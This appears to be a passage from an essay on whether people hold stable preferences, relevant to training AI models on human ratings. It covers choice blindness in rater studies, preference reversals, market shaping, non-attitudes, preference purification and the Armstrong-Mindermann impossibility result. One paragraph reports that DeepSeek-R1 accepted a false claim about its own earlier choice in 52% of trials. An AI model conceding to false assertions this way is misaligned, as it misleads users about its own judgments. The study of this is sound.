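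Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none of their four. In one case, a worker compared two replies about why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next screen showed the other reply instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The worker praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

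Only 42 of the 200 justifications (21%) drew on the swapped-in reply. Another 69 (34.5%) matched the reply the worker had actually chosen, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". The other 18 were the objections. Wu treats the 69 as a sign of implicit detection. But a worker who has just read both replies can justify their choice from memory, without rereading the text on the screen. If these workers did that, they missed the swap because they weren't looking at the text, which is little evidence of how well they knew their own preference.

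Some workers noticed the swap but didn't mention it when justifying their choices. Eleven objected at least once, and nine others described the swap only in a final questionnaire, so 40% showed some awareness. The sample was also small, and the 200 trials were not independent because they came from only 50 people.

The workers also had little reason to hold firm views. The replies were unfamiliar text, and workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of these pairs may have offered little to prefer, although people can disagree and still each have a clear preference. The workers could not see the two replies side by side when they wrote their justifications, whereas professional rating tools often keep both on the screen.

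Wu argues that undetected swaps are equivalent to corrupted training data. In ordinary rating work, however, developers record the worker's original choice, and nobody swaps the reply afterwards. Wu also reversed labels in the training data for two reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the average gap between the scores for preferred and rejected replies. The experiment measures how much damage wrong labels would do, but not how many labels are wrong.

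Replacing the workers with language models would not necessarily solve the problem. Wu had 15 models pick the better reply and explain why, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the other. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, but they could still see their original answer in the conversation. When that answer gave the choice without reasons, six models still corrected the mistake nearly every time, but DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice in 52% of cases, up from 1.5%.

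### What an explanation is worth

An explanation is strong evidence of an earlier preference only if people without that preference are much less likely to give a similar one. In the face experiment, explanations that followed a swap were as detailed and confident as the others. In Wu's experiment, justifications for undetected swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. So if our user picks the tender draft and persuasively explains why tenderness suits the occasion, the explanation is only weak evidence that they wanted a tender speech before they saw the drafts.

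A user's reasons are also not evidence that the user had no such preference beforehand. The people in these experiments had made a real choice moments earlier, and some of their explanations still matched that choice. A tester who needs to know whether the preference came first has to look beyond the user's reasons, for instance at whether the user gives the same answer on another day.

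## Which preferences are stable, and does experience settle them?

Many preferences stay the same from one day to the next. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, give the example of a parent who has owned a heavy stroller and is certain that the next one should be light. A first-time parent doesn't yet know whether to want a heavy stroller, which might be steadier, or a light one, which might be easier to steer. Hoeffler and Ariely argue that people construct their preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience, because working everything out afresh each time would waste effort.

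The dispute is about whether experience uncovers a preference that the person had all along, creates one, or only teaches people to avoid answers that conflict.

### Plott's discovered preferences

Charles Plott, one of the two economists who tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later argued that experience uncovers preferences. He set out this *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarizes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, everyone has coherent preferences but doesn't always act on them. People are prone to many biases when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough practice, feedback and at stake, their choices come to reflect stable underlying preferences. On this view, a gambler who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other is making a mistake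 due to inexperience.

Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott treated rational behavior as if it needed no explanation and used psychology only to explain errors. He compared this to studying vision by explaining only the illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a sign of distance, and studying that error helps explain how they judge distance correctly. So even if practice does make people consistent, researchers still need to explain how.

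### Markets that removed the reversals

The best evidence for Plott comes from experimental markets. Chu and Chu reported in 1990 that they had forced inconsistent participants to act as money pumps. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that those who repeated the same tasks quickly stopped giving exploitable answers and also avoided reversals with new bets.

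In 2003 Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that this learning even extended to imaginary lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could lose money. People mainly responded by putting lower values on the long shots. Cherry and Shogren later got similar effects just by teaching people about money pumps with hypothetical examples, and those people then also put lower values on unlikely prizes in other settings.

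That last result fits poorly with Plott's hypothesis. People who lose money learn that two of their answers conflict, but not which one was wrong. Those who lower their prices for every unlikely prize may have learned a rule about long shots rather than how much they like them. Loomes and colleagues add that ordinary shoppers rarely meet a money pump outside a confidence trick, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of everyday experience.

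In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had participants price bets in a more market-like setting, a second-price auction in which the person with the lowest asking price sells but receives the second-lowest. The usual reversals appeared in the first round. After five rounds, people's prices generally agreed with their choices, and the usual kind of reversal was no more common than the opposite kind. Participants who priced bets individually, without an auction, had similar results at first but different results by the end. So the change seems to have come from the market and not from repetition alone.

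Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly concerns the endowment effect, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan studied with mugs. John List studied people who trade sports cards and reported in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003) that market experience played a significant role in eliminating the effect. But people without the bias may be more likely to become traders, so in a follow-up with the same main title, List (2011) gave people market experience as part of the experiment. He found that experience alone could remove the effect.

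These traders may have learned how to trade rather than what they want. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish uncertainty about which item a person prefers from uncertainty about trading, and suspect that uncertainty about trading matters more. A collector might know which of two cards they like better and still refuse to swap because they are wary of the deal. Experience also does not remove every anomaly. List (2002) found that some professional card dealers still made "more is less" errors, in which people value the better of two options less.

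### Consistency without discovery

The rival explanation is that market prices shape people's preferences. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden proposed in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003) that people with only a vague idea of what something is worth to them will adjust their prices towards the last market price they saw, even if that price is irrelevant.

In a second-price auction, shaping could remove a reversal by itself. Suppose a seller chooses the safer bet over the long shot but asks £3.50 for it and £4 for the long shot. The market price is the second-lowest asking price in her group. Asking prices for long shots vary widely, so the second-lowest may be far below the average. Suppose the market prices are £2.50 for the long shot and £3.30 for the safer bet. If she moves each of her prices halfway towards the market price, she will ask £3.25 for the long shot and £3.40 for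 the safer bet. Her prices now match her choice, but she has learned nothing about how much she likes either bet. Cox and Grether's data contained signs of this, because participants' asking prices were related to the market prices they had already seen.

In their 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues removed this bias by using the middle price in each group as the market price. They ran each auction six times with 175 students. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, and among the traders who set the market price it was no longer distinguishable from zero, which fits Plott's hypothesis, but the reversals persisted. In the first round, 49 students chose the safer bet but asked more for the long shot, and 10 did the opposite. In the sixth round the figures were 42 and 19, so total reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61. With buying prices, the figures went from 39 and 10 to 41 and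 12.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little sign that people moved towards market prices, but strong evidence that they lowered their bids after a bad result. Moderate market experience removed the usual preference reversals. With more experience, people began to make the opposite kind, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher. Someone uncovering a fixed preference should have stopped adjusting once they reached it.

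The clearest demonstration of shaping comes from Tufano (2008), *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* Tufano randomly assigned 200 students to 32 small markets and asked how much they would need to be paid to drink 60 ml of a mixture of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a British soft drink. In each of six rounds, students who asked for less than the middle price in their market drank the mixture and earned that price. If the students were discovering how much they disliked the drink, the average price should have stayed similar across markets, because the students had been assigned to them at random.

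Instead, prices in the different markets diverged. The market a student was in explained 17% of the variation in prices in the first round, about what chance would produce, and 57% by the sixth. Everyone had tasted the drink before the first round, so students could learn little about it from other people's prices. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, likewise found that uninformative price cues affected what people would pay or accept, and that further market experience sometimes strengthened the effect.

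Seeing how bets turn out may help more than seeing prices. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (2018), Kim and Hoffman had 42 people watch each of two bets played ten times before making any decisions, while 35 others decided without a demonstration. Among those who chose the safer bet and priced the two bets differently, 56% of the 16 people who hadn't seen the demonstration made the usual reversal, compared with 27% of the 26 who had. These groups are small, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, shaping and fear of losing money can't explain it, because the demonstration involved neither market prices nor penalties.

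Markets seem to correct some mistakes about trading. They are much less reliable for finding out what someone wanted beforehand, because people in a market can become more consistent by copying each other's prices.

### Hard choices, easy choices and acquired tastes

Hoeffler and Ariely tried to separate the effects of choosing, effort and direct experience. They first gave 84 students 20 encounters with unpleasant noises, which differed in loudness, length and the number of points the student earned for listening. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third made easy choices, in which one option was the same noise as another but earned fewer points. A fourth made hard choices, in which a noise that was better in one way was worse in another.

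All four groups next made 45 choices between new noises, then rated those noises. The researchers counted how often students' choices contradicted their ratings. Students who had only heard the first set of noises contradicted their ratings in 35% of their first nine choices and 21% of their last nine. Contradictions also became significantly rarer in two of the other three groups, but not in the one that had started with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices had already stabilized that group's preferences. This is plausible but not firmly established, because the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of contradictions.

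The difference in confidence was clearer. Students who started with easy choices were the surest of their preferences, and those who started with hard choices were the least sure. The first group apparently took the ease of choosing as a sign that they knew what they liked. A tester who asks our user how sure they are about the wedding speech may therefore learn more about how difficult the choice felt than about how stable the preference is.

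In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated each oven. They grew faster and more confident, and the share of choices that contradicted their ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Someone picking at random would contradict their own ratings about 67% of the time, so the students' preferences were still far from settled. Their later choices were closer in time to the ratings, which may account for some of the improvement.

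All of this concerns how people decide how much each attribute matters, but tastes can also change direction. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that many people start with light, sweet beers and later come to prefer bitter ones. Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that people can have dispositions before anyone elicits them, so a person may be disposed to like a product they have never encountered. Perhaps some beginners were already disposed to like bitter beer. But nobody can observe such a disposition until the person has drunk a lot of beer, and by then the drinking might have created the taste.

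That objection doesn't show that Simonson is wrong. People reliably differ in what they come to like, and construction alone doesn't explain why two people with the same experience end up with different tastes. But someone can be disposed to like something without wanting it yet, as when a person who would enjoy bitter beer after a year of drinking it doesn't want one today.

### Asking the same question days later

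In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their minds about a difficult moral question. Participants read about pairs of invented kidney patients and decided which of the two should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight facts, such as how many children each patient had, how long they had been waiting and how many years of life they stood to gain. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six of these appeared twice in every session. The researchers analyzed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks and had passed every attention check.

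On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin each time would do so about 35% of the time, so people's answers were far from random, even though the participants were members of the public who had probably never thought about how to allocate kidneys. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly split. People who took longer to decide also changed their answers somewhat more often, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

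Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, though the relationship was weak. People with stable answers came to rely more on the facts that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts, and their choices alone don't show which. The difference matters for an AI system that learns from those choices, because it should follow a person's considered view but not shortcuts they took because they were tired.

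The system also makes more mistakes about some people than others. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices, one common method had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision rules were both unstable than for people whose answers and rules were both stable.

### Non-attitudes and the checks for them

The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on political opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when surveys asked the same people the same political questions months apart, the two sets of answers were only weakly related on several issues. He concluded that many people had no stable attitude for the survey to measure. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers can change a great deal when a survey offers "I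 don't know".

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to the ratings that developers use to train AI assistants. They rank answers by how much each reveals about the rater's values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing. Constructed preferences show what mattered to the rater at the time but may not carry over to another setting. Genuine preferences reveal the most, although some are firmer than others. The researchers treat measurement artifacts separately, as failures of the rating task. For example, one rater gave 47 and then 1 out of 100 to a reply that merely repeated the user's prompt, probably because they had not read it carefully the first time.

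They propose four main checks:

| Check | What the tester does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Shows the same item again later | A non-attitude |
| Rewording | Shows an equivalent item in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | Varies the order in which items appear | The rater is saving effort |
| Interpretation | Compares how different people understand the question | Raters are answering different questions |

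The last check is needed because a consistent rater may be judging something other than what the tester intended. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another, emotionally supportive. Each could rate consistently, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values.

In one public dataset, raters scored nearly identical material twice, and 136 of the 683 pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the material was exactly the same and classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to those inconsistent pairs, not to all ratings. The classification depends partly on the subject. The researchers class wavering over a greeting as a non-attitude, but they would class wavering over whether a neutral reply about Kanye West was suitable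 as a constructed preference.

In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% differed by more than 30. The less consistent half of the raters rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

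This shows that developers can't assume inconsistent ratings cancel out, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone who gives every alarming prompt 100 will look very consistent, so a filter for consistency may favor strict raters over thoughtful ones. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering for consistency produces a better reward model.

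The result is even weaker evidence about users, because the raters were judging the harmfulness of prompts that someone else had chosen, whereas a user has a reason to care about the reply to their own request. The checks are easier to apply to users than the result is. A tester could show our user the same two speeches a few days apart, or swap their order, and see whether the user gives the same answer.

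### When to expect a settled want

People are more likely to have a stable preference about something they know well, but exposure alone isn't enough. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, students said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who were first shown a higher price asked for more, and the difference persisted even after they had heard the noise many times.

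People can have stable preferences without experience when a choice involves few trade-offs. Participants in the kidney study gave steady answers to unfamiliar questions when nearly all the facts favored the same option. By the same logic, a user who has never asked for a wedding speech can still be certain that it should get the bride's name right.

Feedback helps most when it shows people how their choice turned out. A market price only shows what others would pay or accept, and the valuations of Tufano's students moved towards it even though those who sold had to drink the vinegar.

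People probably also learn most from consequences they have lived with, as the parent did with the heavy stroller. There is less direct evidence for this, because apart from List's work with traders, these experiments lasted two weeks at most. Our user has probably never spoken at a sister's wedding before, and won't find out whether the jokes work until it is too late to cut them. If they asked instead for help with a weekly report they had sent to the same manager for two years, a tester would have much better reason to expect a settled preference.

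## Is there a true preference behind inconsistent choices?

When a person's answers conflict, one of them might be right and the other a mistake. The endowment effect is an example. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students selling a mug they had just been given valued it at $7.12. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) points out that this difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

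When people's choices are inconsistent, some economists try to correct the mistaken ones. Others rely only on choices that never conflict, or study people whose choices stay the same. Robert Sugden would stop looking for a true preference and ask what opportunities people have.

### Subtracting the mistakes

Hausman calls the attempt to correct people's answers *preference purification*. Its supporters treat a choice that depends on an irrelevant detail as a mistake, and try to work out what the person would have chosen without that detail. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use this idea to defend "nudges", which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", meaning as judged by the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control.

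Hausman's version follows from his definition of a preference as an all-things-considered judgment. A judgment can rest on bad reasoning, so a preference can be mistaken. He distinguishes satisfying people's preferences from making them better off. But once economists have removed the effects of inattention, overconfidence and similar flaws, he thinks preferences are good evidence of what would benefit people.

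In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a way to correct inconsistent preferences numerically. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments conflict. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers to estimate how the patient distorts probabilities and how much extra weight they give to losses. The doctor then removes both distortions, keeps the patient's valuations of the possible states of health, and picks the treatment with the best average result. If the patient's answers imply that they treat a 10% risk as though it were 20%, the doctor uses 10%. The method assumes that these distortions are errors. If the patient gives the risk extra weight because they dread it, the correction removes part of what they care about.

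People sometimes purify their own preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage described doing so in 1954, after he considered a pair of problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In one problem he had to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and in the other between Gambles 3 and 4. The prizes depend on a ticket drawn from a hundred:

| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
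| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Without seeing the table, many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it guarantees $500,000, but prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Savage did. The table shows why his own theory of rational choice forbids this combination. Within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so they shouldn't affect his choice. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2, so if he prefers Gamble 1 he should also prefer Gamble 3. Savage switched to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error.

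This is about as strong as a case for purification can be, because Savage himself saw the conflict between his choices and said which one was wrong. But he was correcting himself to fit a theory he had helped create, and he admitted that his original answers still attracted him. The theory also didn't determine which answer he should change, since switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would have removed the conflict too.

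### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, a perfect reasoner with consistent preferences who is trapped inside each person's psychological shell. The shell gives the agent poor information and distorts its decisions. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what the agent would do without the shell. Kahneman's objection to Plott applies here too, because supporters of purification use psychology to explain people's errors but not to explain how the agent comes to have consistent preferences.

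A supporter might identify the agent with slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists contrast with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that deliberate thinking evolved later and mainly helps out when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect it to make every decision on its own, let alone to produce a complete and consistent ranking.

Their best argument is a thought experiment based on Thaler and Sunstein's example of a cafeteria, where customers tend to choose whichever food is displayed more prominently. Joe, an ordinary customer, picks the cream cake when it is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is. The manager wants to give Joe what he truly prefers. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information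 ever published. They ask whether the display would still affect what he chooses.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may have no way to calculate how much health is worth how much enjoyment. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever food catches his eye, just as Joe does. If rationality did require him to have a fixed ranking, he would have to pick one arbitrarily, and it would not be a preference that Joe had all along.

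The argument allows for purification in some cases. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same energy on a needlessly expensive tariff are making a mistake, because it's safe to assume they would rather pay less. The same goes for the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment who gave up $10 whatever the outcome because they didn't add two bets together. In both examples, anyone can rank the options by price or payoff without knowing much about the person, which isn't possible when the choice involves a mug or a cream cake.

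Some defenders of purification think it doesn't require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. An economist can ask which preferences would fit together without supposing that any part of the person's mind already holds them. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't determine how much the person values the mug. The person could become consistent by valuing it in both situations at $3.12, at $7.12, or at any price in between.

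In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their reply to Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize. But he accepts that good reasoning can leave some options unranked. In those cases, a choice that depends on how the options are displayed need not be a mistake, and there may be no true preference for an economist to recover.

### Counting only the choices that never conflict

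In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid guessing about what goes on in people's minds. They treat a person's choices as a guide to what is good for that person because the person made them, not because they reveal something deeper. In their view, an economist should follow a person's choices where they agree with each other and accept the ambiguity where they conflict.

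They describe each choice by a menu *X* and a frame *d*. A frame is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an adviser would treat as irrelevant to which option is better, such as an anchor or the order of a list. (If a default gives people useful information, as McKenzie and colleagues argue, it is more than a frame.) Write *C*(*X*, *d*) for what the person is willing to choose. Bernheim and Rangel then define a relation *P*\*, which is read as "is unambiguously chosen over":

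*x P*\* *y* if, for every menu *X* that contains both *x* and *y* and every frame *d*, *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*)

So *x* counts as better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Suppose one student would value the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. In both situations the student would take the mug over $2 and $8 over the mug, so the relation ranks those pairs. For any sum between $3.12 and $7.12, the student's choice depends on the situation, so the relation leaves the mug and the money unranked.

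Inconsistent choices can also leave some options unranked. In the experiment with invented sound systems, some participants chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose one of them picks A when all three are available. This person never chooses B when A is available, so A ranks above B, and never chooses C when B is available, so B ranks above C. But they choose C over A when only those two are available, and A when all three are, so A and C are unranked. The relation is therefore not transitive.

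The relation can't be circular, however. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the person could not choose anything from the full menu, because each option would lose to another. Since people do choose something, at least one of the three comparisons must fail. The proof works for any number of options, provided that the evidence includes the person's choice from the full menu. An adviser who follows the relation will therefore never lead anyone to pay for a series of trades that ends with the option they started with.

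If someone picks an option in any frame that counts as evidence, the relation also never ranks another option on that menu as unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other relation with this property leaves at least as many pairs unranked. When a person's inconsistencies are small, the relation's rankings are close to what economists would have concluded by ignoring them.

The main objection is that the relation often leaves many options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel themselves write that it "may be extremely coarse" when choices conflict severely. Suppose anchors could move one student's price for a keyboard between $16 and $56, the averages for the lowest and highest fifths of Ariely's class. The relation would then rank the keyboard above $10 and below $60, but it would not rank it against $20, $30 or $50. A new frame removes a comparison if it changes a choice, and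 it can never add one.

Bernheim and Rangel propose to recover some comparisons by discarding suspect choices, in which the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors choose differently when they notice the traffic, so stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. It is usually easier to find evidence that someone missed or misread information than evidence of what they want.

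That helps with the traffic example but not the mug example, because sellers and choosers both know what they are being offered. Asking people which of their choices should count doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, the answer is another choice that may conflict with the rest. Infante and colleagues consider discarding choices made with impaired reasoning similar to purification, because it purifies the evidence about preferences, if not the preferences themselves.

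### Learning from people the frame does not move

The relation also requires a lot of evidence about each person, but researchers usually see a person choose in only one frame. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what can be learned from two groups of people who each see a different frame. Suppose people choose between *x* and *y*. In a frame that favors *x*, perhaps because it is the default, 70% choose *x*. In a frame that favors *y*, only 40% do.

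The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change what people prefer.
- The two groups are alike, as they would be if researchers assigned people to frames at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- Nobody moves against the frame, by choosing *x* only when the frame favors *y* and *y* only when it favors *x*.

The last assumption means that anyone who picks *x* when the frame favors *y* would also have picked it in the other frame. That makes 40% who always choose *x*. By the same reasoning, the 30% who pick *y* when the frame favors *x* always choose *y*. The remaining 30% go along with the frame:

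| Group | Chooses when the frame favors *x* | Chooses when the frame favors *y* | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *x* | *x* | *x* | 40% |
| Always *y* | *y* | *y* | 30% |
| Follows the frame | *x* | *y* | 30% |

So 70% of people are consistent, and 40/70 of them, or 57%, prefer *x*. The researchers can work this out even though they can tell which group a person belongs to only if that person chose against the frame they saw.

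The other 30% might all prefer *y* or all prefer *x*, so somewhere between 40% and 70% of the whole population prefers *x*. If some people move against the frame, at least 57% of the consistent people still prefer *x*, but the share in the whole population could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

To narrow the range of 40% to 70%, researchers have to assume something about the preferences of people who follow the frame. The simplest assumption is that they are like everyone else's, which gives a population figure of 57%. A weaker assumption is that they are like those of consistent people of the same age, income and so on. Researchers can then calculate a figure for each group and combine the figures.

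Another method is to change something that makes people more consistent without changing what they want. Suppose extra time to decide raises the share choosing *x* from 40% to 45% when the frame favors *y*, and lowers it from 70% to 60% when the frame favors *x*. The extra time has then made another 15% of people consistent. A third of them (5 of the 15 points) prefer *x*, compared with 57% of those who were already consistent. This suggests that people who follow the frame like *x* less than other people do, though it isn't direct evidence about the 15% who still follow it.

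Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to sign up and 85.9% when they had to opt out. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan. The share of all employees who preferred it could be anything from 49.1% to 85.9%.

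The narrower estimates depended on how Goldin and Reck explained the employees' inconsistency. When they matched employees by pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 71% of those who followed the default preferred to be enrolled. The estimate fell to 56% when they used a model in which people follow the default if they have little to gain by thinking about it. For the whole workforce, the two methods gave 75% and 69%. The conclusion that most employees preferred to be enrolled therefore looks fairly safe, but the data provide little information about the people whose behavior the default changed.

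The method can fail if a bias affects people in both frames. An employee who is too impatient to save may stay out of the pension plan whatever the default, and the calculation will count this as a true preference. A more basic objection is that people who follow the frame may have no preference at all. The range from 40% to 70% assumes that each of them would be happier with one option, even if nobody can tell which. If they construct their preference in response to the frame, the range contains no true share to find. Goldin and Reck recognize this possibility and say that anyone who takes that view should end the analysis with the 57%.

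### Valuing opportunities instead

Sugden concludes that economists should not use preference satisfaction as their standard. In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a review of Sugden's 2018 book, Collins describes this as an attempt to replace utilitarianism with "contractarianism" as the ethical basis of economics. A utilitarian planner adds up everyone's well-being impartially, and so needs to know what is good for each person. A contractarian looks for arrangements that each person would have reason to accept from their own point of view.

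Sugden argues that people have reason to want opportunity. In the simplest form of his criterion, one set of options is better for the person choosing than another if it contains everything in the other set and something more. This holds whether or not the person's preferences are consistent. Someone who wants cake today and fruit tomorrow, or who wants whichever is at the front, can get it from a counter that sells both, without anyone having to decide which of these wants is the true one.

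The main objection is that more options can leave people worse off. Bernheim and Rangel give an example, loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, of a shopper who buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor but buys nothing when there are thirty. Sugden can reply that the shopper was still free to buy the strawberry jam. That is a good answer for someone who values the freedom to choose, but a weaker one for someone who mostly wants jam. Similarly, people who are trying to quit smoking may prefer not to have cigarettes in the house. Sugden responds that responsible people can regard all their choices as their own, including those that conflict with earlier plans, but someone who regrets every cigarette may not see their smoking that way.

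The criterion also leaves many questions unanswered. It can't rank a counter with only cake against one with only fruit, because neither set of options contains the other. It also gives the cafeteria manager no basis for deciding where to put the cake, since customers can buy the same foods either way. For our user, it would rank an assistant that offers both a funny and a tender draft above one that offers only the tender draft. But it wouldn't rank the two drafts against each other, and a grader usually wants to know which is better.

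### Opposite goals, same behavior

More data about people's behavior would not by itself settle the economists' disagreement. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a computer that watched someone for a whole lifetime could not use behavior alone to separate their goals from their errors. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to infer what people want from what they do.

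A person's behavior can be explained in two parts. A reward function *R* scores outcomes by how well they serve the person's goals, and a planner *p*, which includes all the person's biases, turns those goals into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, *p*(*R*). For any behavior and any goal, some planner connects them, so behavior alone can't rule out any goal.

A common model of human choice shows the problem. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the standard way for AI researchers to allow for random mistakes. If *U*(*c*) is the value of option *c* to a person, the probability that they choose it is:

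P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(*c*))

The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks what they value. At zero they choose at random, and as *β* rises they pick the best option more often. Now suppose our user picks the tender draft over the funny one 73% of the time. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Value of each draft to the user | How the user chooses | Chance of picking the tender draft |
|---|---|---|
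| Tender 1, funny 0 | *β* = 1, so they usually pick the draft they value more | 73% |
| Tender 0, funny 1 | *β* = −1, so they usually pick the draft they value less | 73% |

Reversing both the values and the way of choosing leaves every prediction unchanged, just as multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. Watching the user choose between more drafts wouldn't help, because the original and reversed explanations would predict the same choices. An answer to a question is also behavior, so asking the user would help only if the observer assumes that the user is trying to answer truthfully.

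The explanation in the second row seems absurd, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, gives little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Turning one explanation into its opposite takes only two extra instructions, one to reverse the goal and one to reverse the planner, so the two are about equally simple.

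Other bad explanations are simpler than the right one. One is that people have no goals and just behave as they do. Another is that their only goal is to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake. A sensible account of a real person needs much more detail, such as how far an anchor would move that person's price for wine, and for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the bad explanations are close to the simplest possible, and argue without proof that any sensible one must be more complex. Both claims depend on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation is short.

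The result limits what an observer can infer from behavior, so people may still have true preferences. But anyone who claims to have found them has added an assumption that can't be inferred from the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it.

Assuming that *β* can't be negative easily breaks the tie. People are then at least as likely to pick what they value as what they don't, which rules out the second row of the table. But that assumption alone treats every regular mistake as a goal, so customers who keep paying for an expensive energy tariff would seem to prefer it. An observer can avoid this by also assuming something about goals, such as that people would rather pay less for the same energy, or by assuming that certain influences, such as a random anchor, lead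 to errors. Goldin and Reck's assumption that consistent people choose what they prefer serves the same purpose.

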